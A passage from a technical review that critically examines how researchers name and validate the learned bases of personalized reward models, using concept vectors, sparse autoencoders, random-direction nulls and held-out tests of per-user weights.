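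There is some evidence that the categories overlap. Luo and colleagues fitted weights over the 100 heads for each category, then correlated the weights between categories. The weights for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those for both humour and creativity, and the researchers say that some categories may be redundant. The weights for scientific rigour correlated negatively with those for storytelling (−0.35) and chat (−0.46). A single contrast between lively and sober writing could produce most of this pattern.

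"Light and approachable" might therefore describe head 9 better than "humorous", though that is a guess too. One could check it with pairs that differ in humour but match in warmth, formality and length, such as two dry, formal answers, one of which contains a joke. "Humorous" would be a fair name if head 9 still scored the answer with the joke higher, and no longer scored the friendlier answer higher when neither was funny.

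### The best of many tries

Each figure for the best head is the highest score among 100 heads, and the same pairs were used to choose the head and to score it. Some of the 100 scores would be high by luck alone. The following estimate of how high is not from the paper. If a head's choices are random on each of 80 pairs, its accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.25/80), or about 0.056. The best of 100 independent random heads will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above 0.5, which is 0.64. Using 50 components and their negatives gives nearly the same number.

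Luck of this kind can't explain head 9's result. The chance that any of 100 coin-flippers gets at least 81 of 84 pairs right is less than one in a billion billion.

The accuracies of real heads probably vary more than those of coin-flippers. The funnier response in each humour pair presumably tends to differ from the plainer one in the same few ways, so its embedding tends to be shifted in the same direction from pair to pair. Nearly any direction in the embedding space will align slightly with this shift, positively or negatively, and so will be right on clearly more or clearly less than half of the pairs. If the accuracies of arbitrary directions had a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.056, the best of 100 would reach about 0.88 without any of them having a special connection to humour.

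We therefore need to compare the best head with the best of 100 random directions, each tested alone on the same pairs. Luo and colleagues don't report that comparison, although it would require no new data. If the best random direction scored 0.70 on humour, head 9 would be a real discovery, but if it scored 0.93, head 9's accuracy would show only that humour is easy to detect in this embedding. A smaller problem is that the best head may score well partly by luck. Choosing it on half of the pairs and reporting its accuracy on the other half would fix this.

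### Random heads after a few examples

Luo and colleagues do report random directions in a different test, where they mixed all 100 heads instead of using one at a time. For each RPR category, they took five labelled pairs and gave head i the weight

k_i = exp(−L_i) / Σ_j exp(−L_j)

where L_i is the head's average Bradley-Terry loss on those five pairs. The loss is small when the head gives the labelled response a clear lead. Because the pool contains each component and its negative, a component that doesn't help in either direction gets equal weights for both, and they cancel. If the losses are 0.4 for the component and 1.0 for its negative, the weights are in the proportion 0.67 to 0.37, so the component counts with a net strength of 0.30.

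The researchers repeated the procedure with 100 random heads in place of the components. They drew the heads' values from either a uniform or a Gaussian distribution and scaled every head to the same length. The table gives overall accuracy on the five RPR categories. The last column is for an instruction-tuned language model that had not been trained as a reward model.

| Heads | Gemma-2B reward model | Llama3-8B reward model | Gemma-2-9b-it |
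|---|---|---|---|
| Single trained head, no adaptation | 0.714 | 0.844 | 0.746 |
| 100 random heads, uniform | 0.848 | 0.823 | 0.630 |
| 100 random heads, Gaussian | 0.771 | 0.875 | – |
| 100 heads from principal components | 0.900 | 0.931 | 0.796 |

With Gemma-2B, the principal components gained 19 percentage points over the single trained head, and uniform random heads gained 13. Arbitrary directions and five examples were therefore enough for most of the improvement. On scientific rigour, both had an accuracy of 0.907. On humour, the random heads reached 0.907 and the components 0.975, which supports the suspicion that humour is easy to detect in this embedding.

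An ensemble of trained heads did much worse than either, at 0.721, presumably because the heads agreed so much that adaptation had little variation to use.

The components still beat the random heads in every column, and this is good evidence that they are a better set to mix from. The gap is largest for the ordinary language model, at almost 17 points. Perhaps training a reward model already arranges its embedding so that even random directions pick up things people care about, whereas in an ordinary language model it takes more work to find them. (The paper's text gives 26% as the gain over the single trained head for this model. The figures in its table give about 7%, and 26% is the gain over the random heads.)

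The size of the components' advantage is uncertain. Uniform heads scored almost eight points higher than Gaussian heads with Gemma-2B, but five points lower with Llama3-8B. In thousands of dimensions, both methods should produce almost equally random directions if they are centred on zero, so much of these differences may come from which heads happened to be drawn. The published standard deviations cover 20 choices of the example pairs, but not repeated draws of the heads.

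The test measures only mixtures, so we can't infer from these results what any single component means. Together, 100 random directions reached 0.848, although nobody would think to name any one of them. A set of bases can evidently adapt well to humour or storytelling without containing a basis for either.

With Gemma-2B, the weights for safety were spread fairly evenly over the 100 heads, whereas the weights for ordinary chat were mainly on the first few. We would roughly expect this if no single component represented safety, but the weights would also look even if the example pairs weren't very informative.

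Luo and colleagues didn't examine the heads one by one. They warn that their method doesn't control what each head represents, so a head could pick up a harmful preference unnoticed. Their abstract calls the components "meaningful preference dimensions", which is a stronger claim than the tests support for individual heads.

### Names from the highest and lowest scores

Shenfeld and colleagues used the other method, having GPT-4 name each dimension from the responses that scored highest and lowest on it. They had built 84 simulated users from seven style attributes, giving each user two traits, such as wanting formal and concise answers. All the users judged the same 100 pairs of responses.

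The prompt described the responses only as "sorted by some unknown criterion". It didn't list the seven attributes, so GPT-4 could not pick its labels from them, but some of its labels still matched. This is evidence that the fitted model contained the attributes.

It is weaker evidence about individual axes. The researchers compared the labels with the attributes in words, without scoring the match. They write that the categories closely resemble the attributes, but in their figure caption they claim only to have recovered some of the axes. The prompt also asked for a description in every case, so GPT-4 would presumably have named a random direction too, and the test included no random direction for comparison.

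The researchers instructed a model to write the responses with the same traits that defined the users, so one response in a pair might be long and formal and the other engaging and confident. The responses therefore differed mainly in the seven attributes. If we sort them along almost any direction in which they vary a lot, the two ends will probably differ in length or formality, even if that direction mixes several attributes.

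The named axes also depend on the arbitrary scale of each basis, because they are principal components of the scores on all the bases. Making one basis ten times longer and its weights ten times smaller would shift the first component towards that basis without changing any prediction. GPT-4 might then read different responses and return a different label.

### Names from the users near a basis

Lee and colleagues mention styles such as conciseness, formality and empathy when they define a basis, but only as examples. The labels in their figure do come from data, though rather indirectly.

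In their method, Variational Reward Factorization, each basis has a reward function that scores responses and a location in a "preference space". The method also places every user in this space, and users give more weight to the reward functions of nearby bases. To label a basis, the researchers took the five users closest to it, sampled ten of their choices, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what drove those users to prefer the chosen responses. The labels include "Conversational & Natural", "Thorough & Genuine" and "Empathetic & Principled".

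A label made this way describes the choices of up to five people. Those choices reflect the basis these people share, but also the other bases and whatever nearly everybody likes. Training links a basis's location to its reward function, so the label may well fit both, but it could also describe a quality that the basis's own reward function hardly scores.

The separation between the bases has a similar limitation. The training objective includes a term that pushes their locations in the preference space apart, and without it accuracy on one dataset fell by 3.6 points. The term doesn't apply to the reward functions, so two bases could be far apart in that space and still score responses in much the same way. The number of named bases is also partly a choice. The labelled model has eight, but accuracy on the same data, PRISM, was highest with twelve.

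The researchers then had Claude assign each choice of four example users to one of the eight labels, and the resulting profiles fit the users' positions in the space. This is a helpful illustration but a weak test, because the labels came from choices made by nearby users, and Claude had to pick one even if none applied.

Lee and colleagues could have run a much better test of the labels using responses from another experiment, in which they had GPT-5 mini write eight responses to each prompt, one in the style of each label. They could have scored all eight with each basis alone and checked, for example, whether the "Empathetic & Principled" basis ranked the empathetic and principled response first. They used the responses only to compare how well complete user rewards choose among candidates, which tests personalization, not the labels.

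### Matching single bases to known factors

Researchers can check names against the truth with simulated users, because they decide what those users care about. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) created a good setting for this check in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. They defined 13 features that a program can compute exactly, including a response's length, its number of adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated user likes or dislikes each feature, which allows 2¹³ (8,192) different users, and always picks the response with the higher total.

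Their model has the same form as the others, and they trained it on these users' choices without giving it the 13 features. It predicted about 70% of 500 new users' choices correctly, using 32 learned features and ten example choices from each new user. A linear model that re-weighted the features of an ordinary reward model did no better than a single reward for everyone, so learning from the differences between users helped.

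Barreto and colleagues write that each learned feature "can be interpreted as a criterion used by humans to express their preferences". They say this when they define the model, before any experiment. Their main results are prediction accuracies, which can't support the claim because any re-mixing of the 32 features would predict equally well. There are also only 13 real features, so at least 19 of the learned ones would have no counterpart in a one-to-one match.

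Testing the claim would require scoring fresh responses with every learned feature and every true one. If the claim is right, each true feature should have one learned feature that follows it closely and hardly responds to the other twelve. When likes and dislikes are equally common in the simulation, the users' weights are independent and far from Gaussian, so independent component analysis could in principle find the right axes. Varimax would have no such guarantee, because its theorem requires a kurtosis above 3 and weights of +1 and −1 have a kurtosis of 1.

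Lee and colleagues also trained on the PersonalLLM benchmark, whose simulated users are, like those of Bose and colleagues, mixtures of ten existing reward models. Their method worked best with eight bases, too few to match the ten reward models one to one. It still predicted 95.3% of choices when users' mixtures differed most. A single reward shared by all users predicted 90.4% in the same setting, so the ten models must agree on most pairs. A missing or mixed-up basis would therefore cause few wrong predictions.

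## Can concept vectors tell us what a learned direction means?

To name a learned reward direction, researchers can also compare it with concept vectors, which are directions in the same embedding space whose meanings the researchers chose.

### From contrasting texts to a cosine

To make a concept vector for confidence, a researcher has a language model write pairs of responses to the same prompts, one confident and one hesitant. A frozen model turns each response into an embedding. The researcher then subtracts the average embedding of the hesitant responses from that of the confident ones:

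c = average of e(x, y_confident) − average of e(x, y_hesitant)

Anything the two sets share, such as the topics of the prompts, cancels out, but every systematic difference between them remains, including differences unrelated to confidence. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that contrasting texts often also differ in length, syntax and answer format, so the vector may encode those differences instead of the concept.

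The researcher then computes the cosine between the concept vector and the learned direction, as for two population directions. Unrelated directions rarely have a cosine of exactly zero, so we need to know how large a cosine chance can produce. Researchers usually estimate this by drawing thousands of random directions and computing the cosine of each with the concept vector. In d dimensions, these cosines have a standard deviation of 1/√d. For 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016, and 95% of the cosines fall within 0.031 of zero. A learned direction "clears the null" if its cosine lies outside that band.

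### Eleven concepts and the population direction

Eldagla and colleagues ran this test on the population direction, which they fitted to 941 Community Alignment users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 550 pairs of texts for eleven concepts, and a language model screened the pairs. They used 10,000 random directions as the null.

The researchers also tested the Skywork model's own reward direction, called the pretrained head. To see what the Community Alignment users' choices added, they removed the head's component from the population direction and tested the remainder, called the residual.

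| Concept | Population direction | Pretrained head | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.077 | 0.252 | 0.070 |
| Helpfulness | 0.065 | 0.494 | 0.051 |
| Fluency | 0.062 | −0.042 | 0.063 |
| Diversity | 0.060 | 0.408 | 0.048 |
| Formatting | 0.053 | 0.362 | 0.043 |
| Repetition | −0.041 | −0.394 | −0.030 |
| Factuality | 0.035 | 0.457 | 0.023 |
| Sycophancy | −0.032 | −0.401 | −0.020 |
| Safety | 0.030 | 0.424 | 0.018 |
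| "Values" | 0.030 | 0.444 | 0.017 |
| Creativity | −0.022 | −0.383 | −0.011 |

The population direction's cosine falls outside the null band for the first seven concepts, and the residual's does for the first five. Neither does for the concept called "values". This is a weak negative result, because the cosine for "values" is 0.0295, just inside the band, and factuality's is 0.035, just outside it. That difference is far smaller than the standard deviation of a random cosine. Testing eleven concepts at the 5% level should also produce at least one false positive about half the time. Dividing the 5% by eleven to correct for this raises the threshold to about 0.044, and only the first five concepts pass.

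The alignments in the table depend on what people chose. Comparing a fitted direction with random ones isn't enough to establish this, because fitting tends to produce directions along which real texts vary. Concept vectors also come from real texts, so the two could align whatever people had chosen. Eldagla and colleagues tested this by flipping each pair's label with probability one half and refitting the model. The new direction predicted choices no better than chance, and no concept's alignment with it exceeded the null.

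### A cosine can be significant and small

The largest cosine, 0.077 for confidence, is about five standard deviations from zero, so it is very unlikely to be chance. But the share of a direction's squared length that lies along a concept is the square of the cosine, which for confidence is about 0.6%. If all eleven concepts were perpendicular, they would together account for 2.6% of the population direction.

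Noise in the fit lowers these figures somewhat. The fits to two halves of these users have a cosine of 0.372 with each other. A rough correction based on that cosine would raise 0.077 to about 0.10, or 1% of the direction. Even then, almost all of the vector lies outside the named concepts.

However, a small component of a vector can have a large effect on its scores. In the separate fit to 200 Community Alignment users, the learned direction had a cosine of 0.055 with the pretrained head, so the head's component made up only 0.3% of the direction's squared length. Removing that component cut the correlation between the direction's scores and the head's scores from 0.749 to 0.078, and it cut accuracy on unseen pairs from 70.5% to 66.3%.

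The 0.6% figure for confidence could likewise understate its importance if responses vary a lot along its vector, or overstate it if they vary little. The correlation between the population direction's scores and the concept vector's scores on ordinary responses would be more informative. Computing it requires no new data, but Eldagla and colleagues report it only for the head.

Their figures don't support their other conclusion, that the population direction inherits most of its concept alignment from the head. Removing the head's component doesn't reduce any concept's cosine by as much as half. It lowers the cosine for confidence by 9% and those for helpfulness, diversity and formatting by about a fifth, and slightly raises the cosine for fluency.

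### Comparing lists of features

A sparse autoencoder lets researchers make a comparison without choosing the concepts beforehand. This network learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each embedding as a sum of a few of them. Because any one text uses only a few features, researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognizable thing, such as an apology or a block of code.

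Researchers have applied the technique to reward models. *SAFER* (2025) rates features for their relevance to safety, keeps those with the top rating, and tests them by using them to corrupt or clean up preference data. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the dictionary into the reward model, so one can trace a score to a small number of features.

Eldagla and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on 62,984 PRISM responses, with 256 features active for each response. They then compared the 50 features closest to the population direction with the 50 closest to the pretrained head. The two lists shared one feature for PRISM and two for Community Alignment, giving Jaccard overlaps (features on both lists divided by features on either) of 0.010 and 0.020. Two random lists of 50 would share 0.15 features on average.

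This shows that the population direction isn't a copy of the head, but that was already clear from the cosines of 0.012 and 0.055. Two nearly perpendicular directions will usually have different nearest features. The researchers also point out that removing the head's component leaves the feature list unchanged on PRISM and mostly unchanged on Community Alignment, where the overlap is 0.754. This is expected, because the removal takes away only 0.3% of the vector. The two directions' scores correlate fairly strongly (0.63 on PRISM), so they can reward much the same responses despite their different feature lists.

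The comparison also leaves the features unnamed, so we can't tell from it what the population direction favours. To name them, someone would have to read the texts that activate each of the 50 features, and would face the same difficulties as in naming a basis from its highest-scoring responses.

### Eleven names for far fewer directions

The eleven concept vectors overlap heavily. The vectors for safety and "values" have a cosine similarity of 0.98, which is an angle of about 11 degrees. Their rows in the table are almost the same because the two vectors measure nearly the same thing.

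Eldagla and colleagues summarize the overlap as an effective rank. They start with the singular values of the set of vectors, which measure how far the set extends in each independent direction. They then rescale these values to add up to one and take the exponential of their entropy. For eleven vectors of equal length, the effective rank ranges from 1 if they are identical to 11 if they are perpendicular. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.98 have an effective rank of about 1.4. The library of eleven concepts has an effective rank of 3.48, and the five they group as quality concepts have an effective rank of 1.54.

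The head's column in the table looks like a single contrast between good and bad answers, with helpfulness, factuality, safety and "values" at one end and repetition and sycophancy at the other. "Seven of eleven concepts" therefore does not count as seven separate findings. A text that a language model writes to show poor values is probably a poor answer in other ways too.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, discuss a similar problem with vectors for emotions. A vector for calm made by comparing calm texts with texts showing many other emotions, most of them negative, mainly captures the difference between pleasant and unpleasant. To address this, they pair each concept with a named opposite and have the generator write both stories from the same setup. This should help, but it can't fully solve the problem, because Eldagla and colleagues also used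 matched pairs meant to differ in only one concept.

For their later simulations, Eldagla and colleagues dropped every quality concept except diversity and added six style concepts. The new library of twelve concepts had an effective rank of 5.19, which is better than before but still less than half the number of concepts.

### The same prompts and another writer

The vectors also depend on which language model wrote the texts. Eldagla and colleagues had two models write texts for six concepts from identical prompts. To see how much of the disagreement between the two models' vectors was noise, they split each model's text pairs in half and made a vector from each half.

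| Concept | Cosine between the two models' vectors | Cosine between halves, for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.248 | 0.850 and 0.945 |
| Confidence | 0.758 | 0.972 and 0.952 |
| Fluency | 0.775 | 0.971 and 0.942 |
| Diversity | 0.831 | 0.956 and 0.986 |
| Formatting | 0.930 | 0.990 and 0.981 |
| Creativity | 0.953 | 0.961 and 0.981 |

The average agreement across models is 0.667, while split halves agree at 0.85 to 0.99, so noise can't explain the disagreement between models. Repetition is alarming because its two vectors point in partly opposite directions, even though the researchers inspected both sets of texts and found them correct. Perhaps one model repeated whole sentences and the other restated the same point in new words, but that is a guess. A researcher with only one of these vectors would have had no warning, because each was reliable by the split-half test.

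Repetition also accounts for much of the low average; the other five concepts average 0.85. Similarly, when Scherbakov and colleagues had two models write roughly two million stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, the median cosine between the two models' vectors was about 0.87. A typical concept vector thus seems to stay fairly similar when the writer changes, but an occasional one changes completely.

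When the effect is small, concept vectors built from two models' texts may agree fairly well and still give different results. The diversity vector's alignment with the population direction cleared the null with the first model's texts but not with the second's. If the part of the vector that changed had been unrelated to the population direction, the second cosine should have been about 0.05, give or take 0.01, which would still have cleared the null. Some of the original alignment may therefore have come from quirks in the first model's writing, although one such failure in six could also be chance. The researchers didn't repeat the test for helpfulness, safety or "values".

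*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) also shows how much the texts matter. Nadaf made his own concept vectors and compared them with the same Skywork head. His cosine for confidence was 0.261, close to the 0.252 that Eldagla and colleagues found, but his cosine for helpfulness was 0.290, compared with their 0.494.

### Can averaging or causal tests repair the method?

Eldagla and colleagues recommend either naming the generator with every result or averaging each concept vector over several generators. Averaging should work well for ordinary concepts. Suppose each generator's vector combines a part shared by all generators with a part unrelated to the others. If the vectors from any two generators have a cosine of 0.87, a single generator's vector would have a cosine of 0.93 with the shared part, an average over two generators 0.96, and an average over five 0.99.

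Averaging is also affordable, since Scherbakov and colleagues generated all their stories for about $500. Their vectors also transferred well between the two models that wrote the stories. When a vector made from one model's stories was tested on pairs written by the other, it ranked the story showing the concept above the one showing its opposite more than 99% of the time.

Sample size also matters. With eight stories on each side, a vector separated new stories well, but two such vectors had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the cosine was above 0.9. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) similarly found that seven kinds of prompt gave clearly different vectors for the same behaviour, although the vectors worked about equally well. Concept vectors, like the population direction, can therefore perform well without being stable, and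 an unstable vector gives an unreliable cosine.

Averaging can't remove a bias that all the generators share. If every model writes its "high-values" answers more carefully than its "low-values" ones, the average will include that difference. Averaging also doesn't separate overlapping concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a high reading on one of their vectors may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

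Causal tests are the other proposed fix. In the usual one, steering, a researcher adds the concept vector to a language model's internal activations as the model generates text, then checks whether the text changes as expected. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses steering to screen 58 concept vectors and discards the one for xylophones because adding it did not make the model generate text about xylophones.

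Scherbakov and colleagues ran a stricter test with random vectors as a control. They steered Qwen3-8B away from directions associated with harmful behaviour during attacks designed to make it comply with harmful requests. The average harmfulness score fell from 0.527 to 0.079, and to 0.377 with random directions of matched strength. In Llama-3.1-8B the effect was smaller, from 0.340 to 0.201, but random directions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that these vectors represent something close to what their labels describe, but it doesn't show whether a learned reward direction has the same meaning.

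Nadaf addressed that question more directly by adding multiples of each concept vector to the Skywork model's activations and measuring how much the reward rose.

| Concept | Cosine with the Skywork head | Rise in reward per unit added |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 |
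| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 |

Dividing each effect by its cosine gives almost the same number every time, between 2.8 and 3.0. We would expect this if the vectors were added at or near the last layer. The reward is a weighted sum of the final embedding's numbers, so adding a vector there must change the reward in proportion to the cosine and the vector's length. In that case, the experiment measures the cosine again and gives no separate evidence of what the direction means.

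Confidence and hedging are also near-opposites, yet adding the vector for either one raises the reward by a similar amount. Both vectors probably contain some general quality that the model rewards, and no causal test of this kind would reveal that the labels are misleading. A more informative test would change the texts, for example by adding a hedge to an otherwise identical answer and checking whether the learned direction scores it lower. Eldagla and colleagues did not try this with the population direction.

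### A library made for values

The eleven-concept library would not be a good test for values even with better vectors, because it consists mostly of qualities of writing, along with factuality, sycophancy and safety. All five concepts that remain in the residual belong to style or general quality, including diversity, which the researchers treat as representing the quality group.

The single vector called "values" can't replace a set of value dimensions. It runs only from little to much of "values", so it can't distinguish someone who puts tradition first from someone who puts self-direction first. The test also covered only the population direction, which represents what all users share. Even if that direction had aligned strongly with "values", we still wouldn't know which values any individual basis represented.

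Researchers have begun to build more suitable libraries. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) used about 26,000 examples to make vectors for 20 values from an extended version of Schwartz's list. Each example contrasts an answer that expresses a value with a neutral answer to the same question. Before comparing the vectors, they subtracted the average of all 20 from each, which removes whatever the vectors have in common. The same step could reduce the overlap in the eleven-concept library.

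They then checked whether neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle had more similar vectors than opposed values did. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured similarities was 0.46 for simple average differences and 0.51 for the best method, where 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly. In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the figures fell to 0.24 and 0.33. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) also finds that axes for ten Schwartz values are arranged in a pattern resembling the circle. These vectors seem to contain real information about how values relate, but far from all of it.

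Concept vectors for values may need more text than most. Scherbakov and colleagues found that loyalty versus betrayal and egoism versus altruism were among the slowest 5% of concept pairs in their collection to settle on a stable direction. Vectors generally settled more slowly when the two sides of a pair used similar words, as stories about loyalty and betrayal presumably do.

Neither they nor Abootorabi and colleagues compared their vectors with a learned reward basis. Both worked with ordinary language models, and a cosine between vectors from different embedding spaces is meaningless. Anyone making the comparison would first have to run the texts through the reward model that supplied the basis's embeddings.

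## Do real users differ along the learned bases?

A basis can be interpreted as a dimension of disagreement only if users differ along it. Suppose a fitted model has two bases, care and authority, and every user has weights close to (2, 1). All users then share nearly the same reward, twice care plus authority, and their choices determine only that direction in the span of the two bases. The other dimension may be only noise. It would be wrong to say that these people differ on care and authority, even if the names fit the responses well.

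Fitted weights always vary somewhat between users, because training adjusts them to accidents in each person's choices. Differences between weights are therefore evidence that users differ only if they help to predict choices the model has not seen. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted LoRe to Community Alignment, it matched 99.5% of the training choices but predicted only 61% of new ones. Lee and colleagues took the spread of PRISM users over all eight of their bases as a sign that the bases capture diverse preferences, but their training objective produces some spread by itself, because it pushes the bases apart and keeps users near them.

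### Isolating the user-specific part

A direct test is to hold out some of each user's choices and predict them twice, first with the full model and then with every user deviation set to zero. The difference in accuracy is the contribution of the user-specific part.

Another test is to predict a user's held-out choices with that user's own reward direction, and then with the direction of a random other user. If the model has learned real differences between people, their own directions should predict their choices more accurately. This comparison doesn't depend on how the fit divides a reward into shared and individual parts.

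Papers that introduce a new method usually run a weaker test, comparing the personalized model with a separately trained shared reward. Any difference may simply mean that training worked better for one of the two. In results from Eldagla and colleagues, a single direction fitted by ordinary logistic regression predicted 57.6% of PRISM choices and 64.9% of Community Alignment choices. Their population direction, also a single direction for everybody on the same embeddings, predicted 63.3% and 70.5%. Better training of the shared part therefore raised accuracy by more than five points without any personalization at prediction time.

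### Gains over one shared reward

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on real people's choices from two sources. The first is a set of judgements on summaries of Reddit posts. They kept the 40 workers who had made at least 50 comparisons, learned the bases from 20 of them, and fitted only user weights for the other 20, with 50 comparisons each. The second is PRISM, where they learned the bases from 643 users and adapted to 643 new ones. The shared reward they compared with LoRe used the same frozen embeddings, so the embeddings can't explain the difference between the two.

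Lee and colleagues later reran LoRe alongside their own method, Variational Reward Factorization. They trained all of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, instead of freezing it. The table shows the percentage of unseen pairs that each model predicted correctly, averaged over both the users who supplied training data and new users.

| Data | One shared reward | LoRe | Variational Reward Factorization |
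|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, original LoRe experiments | 63.7 | 66.5 | – |
| Reddit, later re-run | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| PRISM, original LoRe experiments | 62.5 | 71.0 | – |
| PRISM, later re-run | 60.1 | 60.0 | 61.8 |

In the re-run, LoRe's advantage shrank from 2.8 points to 0.8 on Reddit and disappeared on PRISM. The re-run used a different language model and constructed the pairs differently, so it isn't an exact replication. A preprocessing fault also affected LoRe's published figures.

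Even if the original PRISM result is taken at face value, the gain seems too large to come from individual differences. For new users, LoRe reached 71.0% with an average of fewer than four example choices per user, while the shared reward reached 61.0%. Four choices between two responses have only 16 possible outcomes, so they can't reveal much about a person. A ten-point gain from so little information more likely comes from something in the bases that helps with nearly everyone. Giving every new user the same average weights would have tested this, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

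LoRe's lead on the Reddit data also shrinks with more comparisons, which casts some doubt on the reason for that lead. The table uses 150 comparisons per worker. With 100, the shared reward scored 60.0% and LoRe 65.6%, so the extra comparisons raised the shared reward by 3.7 points and LoRe by only 0.9. If LoRe's advantage came mainly from fitting individual workers, more comparisons per worker should help it at least as much as the shared reward. With 100 comparisons from each of 20 workers, the shared reward had 4,096 numbers to fit from only 2,000 comparisons. Some of the gap at 100 comparisons per worker may exist because the shared reward had too little data.

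The gains from Variational Reward Factorization, 1.7 points on PRISM and 2.0 on Reddit, are smaller but more believable, because Lee and colleagues averaged over five runs and used the same language model for both rewards. The training losses differed, though. Variational Reward Factorization trains less strongly on pairs where a user's bases disagree about which response is better, which a single shared reward can't do because it has no separate bases. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, its accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the shared reward's, so user weights and bases alone evidently don't produce the gain.

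On new PRISM users, the method's lead over its closest personalized rival was also largest, at 1.9 points, when it had only one example choice from each user. One choice reveals little about a person's tastes, so this again suggests a better shared reward. The researchers similarly say that users with little data benefit from the population's collective patterns, but they didn't test the model without its user-specific part.

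Other methods add less independent evidence than their number suggests. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) selects Reddit workers by the same rule and also ends up with 40. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report 74.65% on the Reddit data with Llama-3 8B, against 73.25% for the best earlier method. With the older GPT-J 6B, the figures are 66.93% and 66.13%. Changing the language model made far more difference than changing the method, and this comparison doesn't isolate what personalization adds. The method also has no bases to name, because its users share part of an update to the model's internal weights, not a set of reward functions.

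The Reddit workers were also judging summaries. One may have marked summaries down for leaving things out, while another preferred short ones. That difference would be real and predictable, but it would hardly reflect different values.

PRISM results are also harder to interpret because participants mostly chose their own topics. If someone asks mainly for recipes, their user weights can capture what makes a good recipe. Those weights would then predict that person's choices better than a shared reward or a random other user's weights, even if everybody agreed about recipes. To attribute a gain on PRISM to taste, researchers would first need to compare each user's weights with those of users who chose similar topics.

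### Twenty-eight volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues went beyond predicting past choices by having people judge responses tailored to them. Each of 28 volunteers chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The researchers used the first 15 choices to fit the volunteer's weights. For the other 15 prompts, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version of that answer adapted to those weights. The volunteers didn't know that the comparisons had changed. They preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

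This is a good result for a method that had only 15 choices per person and learned its bases entirely from simulated users. But it compares personalized answers only with an unpersonalized default. If most volunteers liked shorter or livelier answers than GPT-4o usually gives, rewriting every answer that way would also have beaten the default. Showing each volunteer some answers adapted to a different volunteer would have shown how much of the gain came from personalization. The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, which suggests that the method worked much better for some people than for others.

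These bases were learned from simulated users who differed in seven style attributes. Even a clear fit to individual volunteers would therefore show at most that the volunteers differ in their style preferences, not that any basis corresponds to a human value.

The method's larger gains come from simulations. In an experiment with PRISM profiles, language models played the users and judged the responses. The method's responses beat unpersonalized ones 76.7% of the time after five answers from the user and 80.2% after ten. Responses guided by instructions the participants had written themselves won 61.9% of the time. Lee and colleagues also used a language model as the judge, having GPT-5.1 decide which response suited a user's profile.

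*PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones and gives a reason for caution about such results. The simulations recovered coarse overall rankings, but on individual judgements they agreed with real people much less than those people agreed with themselves. Research on individual differences depends on those judgements. The simulated users were also far more alike than real users.

### Removing the user deviations

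Eldagla and colleagues tested directly whether users differ along the learned bases, using 200 Community Alignment users with a median of 225 comparisons each. They fitted models with 1 to 20 bases, five times each. The full model was about three percentage points more accurate than the Skywork reward model that supplied the embeddings. Setting every user's deviation from the population direction to zero changed accuracy by only −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, so the population direction accounted for the entire gain.

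A user's own direction also did no better than another user's. The same was true on PRISM, where the researchers used all 1,029 users. The deviations didn't help even for users with unusually many comparisons (the 141 with at least 200, or the 37 with at least 250).

The penalty on user deviations could have suppressed real differences, so the researchers varied it from 0 to 16. They found no gain at any setting. The run with no penalty is hard to interpret, so the runs with moderate penalties are better evidence. Without a penalty on deviations, the best fit would move everything into them, because only the population direction would still be penalized. Removing the deviations should then have ruined the predictions, but accuracy hardly changed, so training presumably stopped long before it reached that fit.

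Reward factorization is supposed to be most useful for new users, who have made only a few choices. The researchers tested this by learning the bases and the population direction from 140 users, freezing both, and fitting only a deviation for each of 60 other users. The accuracies are percentages, and the last column is in percentage points.

| Comparisons from each new user | Population direction alone | With a fitted user deviation | Difference |
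|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adapting to individual users never helped, probably because it fitted noise when there were only five or ten comparisons, and with more comparisons the deviations made little difference. The population direction alone beat the Skywork model by 2.9 points on these new users, about as much as on the users who supplied the training data.

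Adaptation can hurt even when users really differ. Lee and colleagues simulated users by mixing ten existing reward models. PReF predicted 94.4% of choices for users in the training data, but 81.1% for new users with nine comparisons each. One shared reward predicted 90.5% for the new users. Poor results from adaptation can therefore come from the method or from bases that don't suit the new users, as well as from a lack of differences between users.

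Average accuracy can also hide small effects. If personalization had improved predictions by four points for ten of the 200 Community Alignment users and done nothing for the rest, the average would have risen by only 0.2 points, which is about the size of the reported variation.

Accuracy also ignores changes that don't reverse a ranking. Suppose the population direction gives one response a two-point lead, and a user's own tastes reduce it to one point. The predicted winner stays the same, but the chance that the user picks it falls from 88% to 73%. Scoring the predicted probabilities would detect such changes, but the test by Eldagla and colleagues counts only correct rankings.

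### Differences planted on purpose

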